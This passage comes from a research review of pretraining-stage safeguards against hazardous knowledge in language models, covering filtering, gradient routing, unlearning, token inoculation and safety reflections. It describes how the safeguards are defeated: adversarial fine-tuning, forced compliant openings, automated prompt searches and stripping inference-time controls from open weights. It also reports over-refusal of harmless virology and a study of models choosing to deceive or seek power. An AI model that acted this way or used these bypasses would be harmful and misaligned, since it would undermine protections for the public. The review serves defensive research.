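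If shortcuts explain the higher scores, the false documents distorted the test scores more than they weakened the safeguard. The slightly slower relearning fits this explanation, because a model that had gained hazardous knowledge should have recovered the rest faster. But the weakly falsified papers may also have kept some true statements. If so, the annealing text restored a little of what the filter had removed. Checking the rewritten papers for true statements that match the test answers would help settle the question.

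Both this method and DETER begin with documents that the filter removed, but they use them differently. Training on false biology still rewards the model for predicting biological text, so it teaches the subject's vocabulary and style. Gradient ascent penalises the model for predicting such text without specifying what it should predict instead.

### Keeping the knowledge in parameters the developer can delete

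Filtering and DETER both depend on finding the hazardous documents. Gradient routing is meant to limit the damage when the classifier misses some.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed setting aside part of the network for the unwanted subject. Every document can change every weight in ordinary training, but here the developer multiplies selected gradients by zero so that documents labelled as hazardous change mainly the weights set aside for them. The developer deletes those weights after training.

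Like filtering, the method needs labels. Cloud and colleagues argue that it can still remove more than filtering out the labelled documents would, because of an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled documents first teaches the reserved weights to recognise and predict the subject. Those weights then help to predict unlabelled documents on the same subject, so the remaining error is small and the rest of the network learns less about the subject from them. Deleting the reserved weights therefore also removes much of what the model learned from documents that the classifier missed.

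The researchers' main test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories, from which they tried to remove the ability to write about forests and trees. When some of the relevant stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, and more of it was still missing after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 64 such stories. However, gradient routing also worsened performance on the other stories, especially when more text was routed. When every relevant story had a label, filtering was the most robust method. Combining gradient routing with RMU, a post-training measure, resisted fine-tuning better than either did alone. Few published studies have shown this for a pretraining and a post-training measure together, and this one used a tiny model and a very small fine-tuning attack.

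Two later methods reduce the damage to other subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which treats text differently according to its label:

- Text labelled as hazardous passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
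- Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally.

To measure how much knowledge escapes, Shilov and colleagues define leakage as

leakage = *n_equivalent* / *n_missed*

where *n_missed* is the number of unwanted tokens without a label, and *n_equivalent* is the number that would teach an ordinary model as much as the SGTM model still knows after the deletion. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

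They tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, unlabeled, as if the classifier had missed them. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. In their largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, but it was higher in smaller models. However, Spanish and English are easy to tell apart, whereas there is no clear boundary between hazardous and ordinary biology.

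In a second experiment, with a more realistic subject and a real classifier, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only articles classified as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At the same performance on general subjects, the SGTM model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model and more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. But it needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach a given level of general performance.

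SGTM and filtering were much closer in how much fine-tuning it took to undo them. To predict biology articles as well as an unprotected model, the SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed fine-tuning on 92 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and a model treated with RMU 13 million. SGTM's small advantage over weak filtering may not be real, because it disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning when the team compared the SGTM model with weakly filtered models that were equally good at general subjects.

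These token counts for recovery are hundreds of times higher than the 0.10 million that undid document filtering in *DETER*. The attacker in the Wikipedia experiment needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the entire training corpus contained. The two studies differ in subject, corpus and attack method, so only comparisons within each study are reliable. In both, filtering outlasted or nearly matched RMU.

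### Separate modules for separate subjects

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to larger models and to subjects closer to CBRN misuse. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the network for each restricted subject. The restricted subjects were virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A virology paper always trains the virology module, and about half the time it also trains the shared core. After training, the developer can remove any combination of modules.

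Roland and colleagues measure the capability that remains after a safeguard with a compute ratio, the share of its training that an unprotected model needs to reach the protected model's loss. A ratio of 1 means that the safeguard removed nothing, and lower is better for a restricted subject. With complete labels, GRAM and filtering gave similar results in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When the researchers hid half of the labels in an 800-million-parameter model, the ratio on restricted subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. GRAM was clearly better, but a ratio of 0.60 means that the model still retained substantial knowledge of those subjects.

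GRAM also resisted adversarial fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and resistance grew with model size for both. The attack used about half a million tokens on every model, which was 1.3% of the text on each subject for the 800-million-parameter model and a much smaller share for the 5-billion-parameter model. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed token count explains part of the trend. They also expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge, as it would in a filtered model.

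Gradient routing is therefore about as durable as filtering when the labels are good, and it removes more of the targeted knowledge when many labels are missing. However, the experiments that hid labels artificially may overstate how well it works. When labels are hidden at random, the labelled examples are much like the unlabelled ones, but a real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, which the reserved weights may not absorb as well. The Wikipedia experiment used a real classifier, which somewhat reduces this concern.

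Routing is also more of a substitute for filtering than an addition to it. A developer cannot both remove a document and route it, and absorption only works if the model trains on enough labelled examples of the subject. A developer could remove the most dangerous documents and route the borderline ones, but nobody has tested whether those would be enough to start absorption.

For an open-weight model, the developer must delete the reserved weights before release, since a user could switch a disabled module back on. The developer can keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted researchers, so one training run produces two models. Shilov and colleagues expect the released model, like a filtered one, to be vulnerable when a user pastes hazardous text into the prompt. Roland and colleagues say that later training the model to follow instructions could either "reinforce or erode" the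 separation.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

The methods so far require the developer to sort a huge corpus before training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead start with an ordinary model that has already learned the unwanted subject. They suppress the subject with a standard unlearning method, then use distillation, training a new "student" model to imitate the predictions of the suppressed "teacher". The student does not receive the teacher's weights, so the knowledge hidden in them cannot transfer directly.

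One of their experiments shows why the fresh start matters. They trained two student models to imitate a teacher model that had been trained without the unwanted text. One student started from random weights and the other from the weights of a model trained on that text. Both students gave almost exactly the same answers as the teacher, but when fine-tuned on the unwanted subject, the first learned it about as slowly as the teacher did and the second much faster. Since the teacher was in effect a filtered model, this suggests that distillation adds little resistance beyond what filtering already provides.

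Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried partially damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, models of about 100 million parameters resisted relearning as well as perfectly filtered ones, using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The experiments targeted Korean text and multiplication and division, which are much easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge than hazardous biology is.

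The method also slowed relearning on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, but lowered its general-knowledge score by nearly five points. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off in this model. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to a very short repair stage, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. A developer with more computation and the original data might do better, particularly one already planning to distil a large model into a smaller one for release.

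## Does a model that lacks the knowledge still learn to refuse?

A filtered model may still need to refuse, for example when a user pastes a hazardous paper into the prompt. Whether it can learn to refuse is less certain, because it may not recognise questions about a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data.

Jeff Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021) described an early version of this worry, using racist text as the example. A model that has never seen a racist document can still be asked for an essay defending a racist thesis, and it may write a good one by generalising from other essays. Wu preferred to keep the racist documents in pretraining and then fine-tune the model to argue against them. Wu also predicted that filtering would work less well as models became better at generalising, while fine-tuning would work better as they learned from fewer examples. The essay supports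 these claims with intuitions rather than experiments.

In a post introducing their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues argue that ignorance can protect even where refusals are absent, since a model with no knowledge of bomb-making has little to offer someone who wants a bomb. This is reasonable as long as the model can draw only on its own knowledge.

### Evidence from toxic and harmful text

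Most of the evidence that models need exposure to bad material comes from studies of toxic text, such as insults and slurs. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. Li, Chen and colleagues extended that work in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by studying what happens when a developer also tries to control the model after pretraining.

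They trained a series of models with about a billion parameters, two on each of several text mixtures. Every mixture contained the same amount of clean web text, and text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The mixtures ranged from 20 to 26 billion tokens. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity during text generation. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

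The table compares models trained on clean text with models whose corpus was 10% 4chan. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last two columns show loss on ordinary web text, which rises as a treatment damages the model.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
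|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
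| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the models trained on 4chan data were more toxic than the clean models, but with any of the treatments they were less toxic. The benefit of steering grew as 4chan's share of the corpus rose to 10%, then shrank at higher shares.

Li and colleagues explain this by how distinctly a model represents toxicity. A model has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions in its activations, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

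*Eᵢ* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|

where *vᵢ* is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to length 1. If toxicity is highly entangled with something harmless, steering away from one also disturbs the other. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to represent, rare patterns became less entangled as the team added more examples of them. The evidence in the full models is more modest. Simple classifiers that read toxicity from the activations were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan than in the clean one.

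The size of the benefit depends on the test. Strong steering damaged the 4chan models much more than the clean ones, so comparing models with similar losses is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model under weak steering was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering and had a much lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model under medium steering had almost the same loss and toxicity as the clean model under strong steering. The DPO result is stronger, because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell by more than half at nearly equal loss.

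The team also ran an automated search for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, the search succeeded on 46% of the requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model. With 200 requests, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

For open weights, the first row of the table matters most. Steering is applied while the model runs, so a user who has the weights can leave it out, as they can an instruction in the prompt. DPO changes the weights, but further fine-tuning can undo this kind of training. Once the control is gone, the model trained on 4chan data is the more toxic of the two. An open-weight developer who kept text about weapons in the training data to make a model easier to control would run the same risk, with much worse consequences if the control failed.

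Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to keep the information in harmful text while changing the lesson a model takes from it. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, using classifiers trained on about 10,000 examples that a larger model had labelled. They then had a language model rewrite harmful pages to add context and explain the danger, which produced 100 billion tokens of new text. In one case, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child. They also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons, and turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. They tagged harmful passages during pretraining so that software running the model could steer it away from text likely to lead to the tag.

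This cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model's scores on standard ability tests did not fall, but it refused somewhat more harmless requests. The drop in successful attacks is the result of the whole package, so we can't tell from it how much came from keeping the information and how much from the refusal dialogues or the tags.

Rewriting is also a poor fit for CBRN subjects. Rewritten text can teach a model that an atrocity happened and why it was wrong, which the model should know. But a laboratory method is just as useful to an attacker when it comes with a warning, so a rewrite would have to leave the method out. That would amount to filtering with a safety lesson added.

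### What happened when the missing subject was medicine

Rathi and Radford tested refusal directly in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They started with their largest models trained on data with medical content filtered out, and trained them to hold a conversation. They then fine-tuned the models to give a one-sentence refusal to medical questions of the kind people type into search engines, and to answer general requests normally. They tested the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

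| Pretraining data | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of general requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Medical tokens replaced with a placeholder | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens visible, but not trained on | Slightly below the baseline | Few |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than general requests | Nearly as often as medical questions |

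The models that had lost the most medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions best. Models with little medical knowledge seldom have a good answer to give, so they have a weaker habit of answering for refusal training to overcome. If none of the models refused much before refusal training, the filter increased refusals only when combined with that training, so the two safeguards reinforced each other in the strict sense.

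The doubling is less impressive than it sounds. A refusal rate cannot exceed 100%, so the unfiltered model must have refused at most about half of the medical questions after training meant to make it refuse all of them. Training the unfiltered model for longer might close much of the gap.

The result for document filtering is more worrying for existing open-weight models, because O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents. The document-filtered model refused general requests nearly as often as medical ones, so it had learned to refuse but not which requests to refuse. However, this failure depended on the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused general requests and was only slightly worse than the unfiltered one at refusing medical questions. Document filtering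 may therefore make refusal training less reliable without making it fail entirely.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can refuse medical questions without understanding medicine, just by detecting that they contain words it was never trained on. This would also explain why the result differs for toxicity. A model trained on clean text has seen nearly all the words in a toxic sentence, only in harmless combinations, so it cannot recognize the sentence by unfamiliar words.

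Some of the paper's other results fit this explanation. Simple classifiers fitted to the models' activations could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. The explanation also accounts for the ranking in the table. Replacing medical tokens hides almost all of them from the model, whereas document filtering leaves many of them in pages about other subjects, which makes the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar material less clear.

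But unfamiliarity is a crude signal, because everything the filter removed is equally unfamiliar to the model. When Rathi and Radford tested whether models could distinguish neurology text from infectious disease text, small token-filtered models did substantially worse than either unfiltered or document-filtered ones. They conclude that filtering does not allow fine control over several removed subjects.

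For CBRN misuse, the pretraining filter largely determines what the model can learn to refuse. A cautious filter will remove much ordinary virology along with weapons-related virology. A developer who then trains the model to refuse questions about weapons-related virology should expect it to refuse many ordinary virology questions too. If the filter removed less ordinary virology, the model could learn to refuse more precisely.

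The experiment also did not test the open-book case, in which a user pastes the missing information into the prompt. A virology paper is full of terms unfamiliar to a filtered model, so the model might refuse more readily when given one. But an attacker could first fine-tune the model on biology, which would make those terms familiar and also weaken the refusals directly. Rathi and Radford did not attack the refusal-trained models, so their results show that a filtered model can learn to refuse, but not that the refusals would survive an attack on an open-weight model.

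### Marking the hazardous text instead of removing it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a developer should keep the hazardous knowledge in the model and control when the model expresses it. Their method, token inoculation, adapts an earlier technique in which a developer elicits an unwanted behaviour during training only under a particular prompt, so that the model associates the behaviour with that prompt. Token inoculation uses a special marker instead of the prompt.

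The method starts from a finished, instruction-tuned model and has two stages:

1. The developer continues pretraining on biology papers, with the marker placed before each hazardous sentence. A program scores each sentence by whether its wording is closer to that of laboratory manipulation or of clinical medicine. With the best threshold for multiple-choice questions, it marked about 40% of sentences.
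2. The developer fine-tunes the model on hazardous questions in two versions. With the marker before the answer, the model learns to give the hazardous answer. Without the marker, it learns to refuse the same question.

In ordinary use the marker is absent, so the model should refuse. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with refusal training alone and with RMU, the unlearning method. The table shows their results, in per cent, for a 14-billion-parameter model that had to write its own answers. The hazardous questions come from the biology part of WMDP, and the harmless ones from the virology section of MMLU. A response counts as "Actionable" if at least one of three language-model judges found detail in it that could contribute to a biological threat.

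| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions correct | Hazardous responses judged actionable | Harmless virology refused | Harmless virology correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.5 | 42.7 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
| Token inoculation | 87.9 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 48.2 | 21.7 |
| RMU | 0.4 | 8.4 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 24.7 |

Token inoculation preserved more of the harmless virology than the other two methods, but the model still refused almost a third of the harmless virology questions. Refusal training alone gave the strongest protection but also the most unnecessary refusals. Each row describes a single model, so small differences may not be reliable.

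The RMU row suggests that a model without the knowledge may still need to refuse. The RMU model answered almost every hazardous question, usually wrongly, yet the judges found actionable detail in 13.8% of its responses. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were judged actionable, the share rose to 38.7%, compared with 8.5% for token inoculation. But the judges did not see the correct answers, so they may have counted confident errors as useful detail. RMU also suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, and a filtered model might have less true detail to reveal. The result is still a reason to test the written answers of filtered models, since multiple-choice scores would not reveal this problem.

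### Does retained knowledge make refusals more selective?

Lee and colleagues also ran a randomised test of the claim that refusal needs knowledge. They measured how well a model confines its refusals to hazardous questions with

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. In the table above, token inoculation scores 0.66 and refusal training alone scores 0.49.

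They trained every model from the same starting model and varied the share of hazardous training questions that came with a correct answer, using five levels from 30% to 100%. They kept the refusal examples and everything else the same. They trained five models at each level and excluded one of the 25 because its refusal rates fell outside the limits they had set. They measured how many hazardous questions each model could answer when the marker was present. Models that answered more of them were more selective without the marker, with a rank correlation of 0.54. In a second version with longer written answers and 15 models, the correlation was 0.68.

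This is the most direct evidence that knowledge helps a model refuse precisely, but it is weaker than evidence from a fully randomised comparison. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned the share of correct training answers, but these correlations use the accuracy each model ended up with. Accuracy and selectivity could both be higher in some runs simply because training went well. In the version with longer answers, the correlation with the assigned share itself was 0.52, only just significant at the 5% level.

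Every model in the test also began with the knowledge it had gained in ordinary pretraining, and the low-knowledge models were then trained to give wrong answers to hazardous questions. That may affect a model's refusals differently from never teaching it the subject. To find out whether the result applies to filtering, researchers would have to run the refusal training on models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered data.

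### What a marker offers once the weights are public

Token inoculation works only if the company running the model keeps control of the marker. When Lee and colleagues put the marker where the company's own software would place it, the 14-billion-parameter model refused nothing and answered 80.4% of WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions correctly, slightly more than the 79.2% it had scored before any treatment. Two other model families gave similar results. When a customer typed the marker into a question, the model still refused 88.8% of the time.

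Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware controls the software as well as the prompt, so they could bypass the safeguard without retraining the model. Lee and colleagues state that their threat model excludes people who hold the weights, and that an open-weight release would need other defences that act on the weights.

More refusal training does not solve this. Lee and colleagues gave a model that wrote its own answers an extra round of refusal training with jailbreak prompts. Its accuracy on hazardous questions fell to 1.3% without the marker but was still 43.6% with it, about the same as in the untreated model. A developer could remove the marker from the released files, but the knowledge would still be in the weights, and fine-tuning could probably recover it. Gradient routing suits open release better in this respect, because the developer can delete the parameters that hold most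 of the restricted knowledge.

Token inoculation and filtering also conflict, since a developer cannot mark text that the filter has removed. A developer might filter out the most dangerous text and mark the borderline text, to try to teach the model where the boundary lies. Nobody has tried this, and in an open-weight model it would keep users only from the knowledge that the filter had removed.

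### Does filtering work for knowledge but not for dispositions?

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their results seemed to conflict with the work on toxic and harmful text. Filtering had left their models durably ignorant of hazardous biology. But they reported that Li's and Maini's teams had both found that, after safety training, filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones.

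Their proposed explanation is that filtering works for knowledge but not for dispositions, which they call propensities. Scientific facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents cannot easily work the facts out. Being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request takes no particular facts, so a model can pick up such behaviour from almost any text or from a few examples in the prompt. Wu's racist essay fits this explanation, since a model that can write persuasive essays needs little else to write a racist one.

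To test the idea, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two chat models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, using prompts, activation perturbations and about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples. A grading model then judged whether the replies to 250 new harmful requests were attempts to comply and how successful they were.

The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered model, and substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. Both models held up fairly well against perturbed activations and automated prompt search. Circuit breaking protected both of them, with or without latent adversarial training. Teaching the models to comply with harmful requests but give useless answers was largely ineffective.

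These results support the claim that filtering does little to change a model's dispositions, though only for one pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters each. They are weaker evidence that filtering affects knowledge more than dispositions, because the biology experiments used larger models, a different filter and a test of factual accuracy. A cleaner test would measure knowledge and willingness in the same filtered model.

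Rathi and Radford's work comes closest to that, and it complicates the hypothesis. Refusing medical questions is a disposition, and the token-filtered models learned it from refusal training better than the unfiltered model did. Token inoculation complicates the hypothesis in the opposite direction, because separating hazardous virology from harmless virology is also a matter of disposition, yet it seems to benefit from detailed knowledge of both.

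The two findings are compatible if a model needs more knowledge to draw finer distinctions. A model can learn to refuse a whole subject that it barely knows, because the subject looks unfamiliar, but it will struggle to refuse one part of that subject while answering questions about another. Keeping the hazardous text in the pretraining data makes refusals more selective but also leaves the knowledge in the model.

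Keeping hazardous text in the training data to make refusals more precise may be acceptable for a closed model, because the company can guard the knowledge in other ways. It usually isn't acceptable for an open-weight model, because fine-tuning can remove even precise refusals in a few steps, whereas restoring filtered knowledge takes more work. An open-weight developer who had to choose would therefore do better to filter out the text and accept cruder refusals.

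It is unknown how crude a filtered model's refusals would be on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to refuse, so their results show what the filtered models know but not whether those models could learn to refuse. The models are public, so other researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same refusal training and compare their refusals on hazardous and harmless virology, with and without a paper in the prompt.

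## Does safe behaviour taught during pretraining survive later training?

A filtered model still needs to refuse when a user supplies the missing facts, but a few steps of fine-tuning can remove refusals added after pretraining. Some researchers therefore teach safe behaviour earlier, hoping that later training will damage it less. *DETER* showed that knowledge stays suppressed for longer when it is suppressed early. Safe behaviour taught early can also last longer, but mainly when the developer controls what happens to the model afterwards.

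The usual approach changes the pretraining text but not the training method. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues used rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and tags on harmful passages. Developers can also insert short written judgments of whether the preceding text is safe. The model learns to predict this material along with the rest of the text, and post-training then builds on behaviour the model has already learned.

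### When should the safety text begin?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, reused the material from *Safety Pretraining* and varied when it entered the corpus. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, with or without tags on harmful passages. Until then, each model trained only on text rated as safe. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout, which amounts to filtering out everything harmful.

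The team tested the models after pretraining, after instruction training that included refusals, and again after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. They also compared two ways of generating text. Ordinary decoding samples each token from the ten that the model rates most likely. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag for harmful text.

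| Test | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| Automated search for a prompt | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it relies on the tag, and a model that has seen the tag from the beginning has had more practice connecting it with harmful text. Measurements inside the models support this, since simple classifiers separated safe from harmful text best when tagging had begun at the start. Ordinary decoding doesn't use the tag. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need general language ability first, and that safety text introduced too early could teach it only shallow rules. They did not test this explanation. It also doesn't explain the last row of the table,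 where a later start helped SafeBeam.

Models that started on safety text later were also trained on less of it. The model that started 60% of the way through training, for example, was trained on it for only the remaining 40%. The experiment therefore doesn't separate timing from quantity, although quantity alone cannot explain the results, because more safety text did not always make a model safer. Giving every model the same amount of safety text at different times would separate the two effects.

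For an open-weight model, the column for ordinary decoding matters more, because users can run the model without SafeBeam. On this evidence, the best time to start adding safety text is about a fifth of the way through pretraining. Adding it seems to do little harm to general ability. Average scores on seven ability tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2% across the four models, and the model that had safety text from the start scored highest.

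Immediately after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding. One likely reason is that it had little chance to learn what harmful text looks like, which fits the earlier finding that models trained on some toxic text are easier to make less toxic. But it was also trained without the refusal dialogues, so when the test gave it the beginning of a harmful passage, it had few examples of declining to continue. The comparison can't show which omission mattered more. Testing a model trained on safe text and refusal dialogues, without the rewritten harmful pages, would help.

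The test measured only whether models complied with harmful requests, so this result is not evidence against filtering as a way to limit what models know.

### Teaching a model to check its own text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted safety reflections, which are short verdicts on the preceding text, throughout the pretraining corpus. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe". After each segment they inserted its label, along with the type of harm if there was one. They put an end-of-text marker after each "Unsafe" label so that the model would learn to stop when its own writing became unsafe. They added reflections to the post-training examples in the same way.

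They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and compared all four combinations of including or leaving out reflections in pretraining and post-training. Every version also had ordinary refusal training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version complied with. In the first attack, the attacker writes the opening characters of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. The others use an automated search for a prompt that makes the model comply, on two different sets of requests.

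| Where the model learned reflections | Forced opening | Prompt search, DirectHarm4 | Prompt search, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| Post-training only | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Both stages | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

This is one of the few complete four-way comparisons of a pretraining measure and a post-training measure, and it shows reinforcement in the strict sense. With the forced opening, reflections in pretraining alone made the model about 1 point worse, and reflections in post-training alone made it 47 points better. Using both made it 57 points better, which is about 11 points more than the sum of the separate effects. This interaction is also positive for both prompt searches, at about +3 and +30 points, although much of the +30 comes from the poor AdvBench result of the model with reflections only in pretraining.

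Reflections in pretraining made the later training more effective. They gave no protection by themselves, because post-training without reflections taught the model to answer without checking.

Learning reflections in both stages also made the model better at recognising unsafe responses. Its recall, the share of unsafe responses that it flagged, rose from 80.35% with post-training alone to 91.22%, so it missed fewer than half as many. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, fell from 97.75% to 94.89%. The extra false alarms had no obvious effect on ordinary use. The model gave helpful answers to 96% of harmless requests, compared with 94% for a model without reflections. Li and colleagues think recall improved because pretraining text covers many more contexts than a post-training set can. But models with reflections only in post-training improved quickly with size, so the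 advantage may be smaller at the size of current commercial models. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters.

### What happened under fine-tuning

The main fine-tuning experiments assumed a closed model whose owner lets customers fine-tune it. The owner could mix about 30 safety examples into the customer's data and have its software start every reply with the marker that begins a reflection. Under these conditions, reflections survived benign fine-tuning whether the model had learned them only in post-training or in both pretraining and post-training. Adversarial fine-tuning quickly erased reflections learned only in post-training, while those learned in both stages lasted longer. After the attack, the model trained in both stages complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with more than 75% for the model without reflections and for the chat model from *Safety Pretraining*.

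An open-weight developer has neither of these controls. When Li and colleagues removed both, the rate after adversarial fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%, about as high as with no reflections. After benign fine-tuning, it rose from zero to 20.75%. They tried to make the habit more durable by adding a short hint about the next passage to each reflection, but the rate for that version was 33.5% after benign fine-tuning.

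The paper does not report how a model given reflections only in post-training behaves without the owner's controls, so pretraining may still slow the loss of safe behaviour somewhat. But someone with the weights could, without any training, change the software so that the model never writes a reflection.

### Why other studies disagree about how long the behaviour lasts

Several other teams have added safety text during midtraining or just after it. Their results look contradictory because the training that followed differed.

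The most encouraging results come from *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Zhao and colleagues had models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters write out their reasoning about both harmful and ordinary requests, then trained the models on about 200 million tokens of that text before fine-tuning them on about 10,000 examples. For the 4-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time when half of the fine-tuning examples concerned safety and 7.6% when none did. For a model given the data from *Safety Pretraining* instead, the rate rose from 7.7% to 17.3%, though Maini and colleagues had designed that data for use throughout pretraining. The training stage at which the reasoning text is used also seems to matter. Attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time when the text was used only for fine-tuning, compared with 7.5% when it was used in midtraining. Zhao and colleagues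 did not fine-tune their models on harmful examples.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied a different behaviour, whether a model chooses to deceive people or seek power when it plays an AI assistant. They used the same unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model as O'Brien and colleagues and trained variants of it from scratch. Filtering out discussion of AI cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, and adding stories of AI systems behaving well cut it to 9%. Doing both gave about the same result as adding the stories alone, so the effects of the two measures overlapped. Much of the benefit survived identical post-training. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the stories made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the stories only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well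 as adding them throughout.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports OpenAI's later test of the same stories on a model about the size of its o4-mini. After the model was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, the stories still had some effect on its answers to questions resembling them. On realistic conversations and tasks, models trained on stories of good AI behaviour no longer differed consistently from those trained on stories of bad behaviour. This was a hard test because the later training had no safety component, but it was much closer to how developers now train their models.

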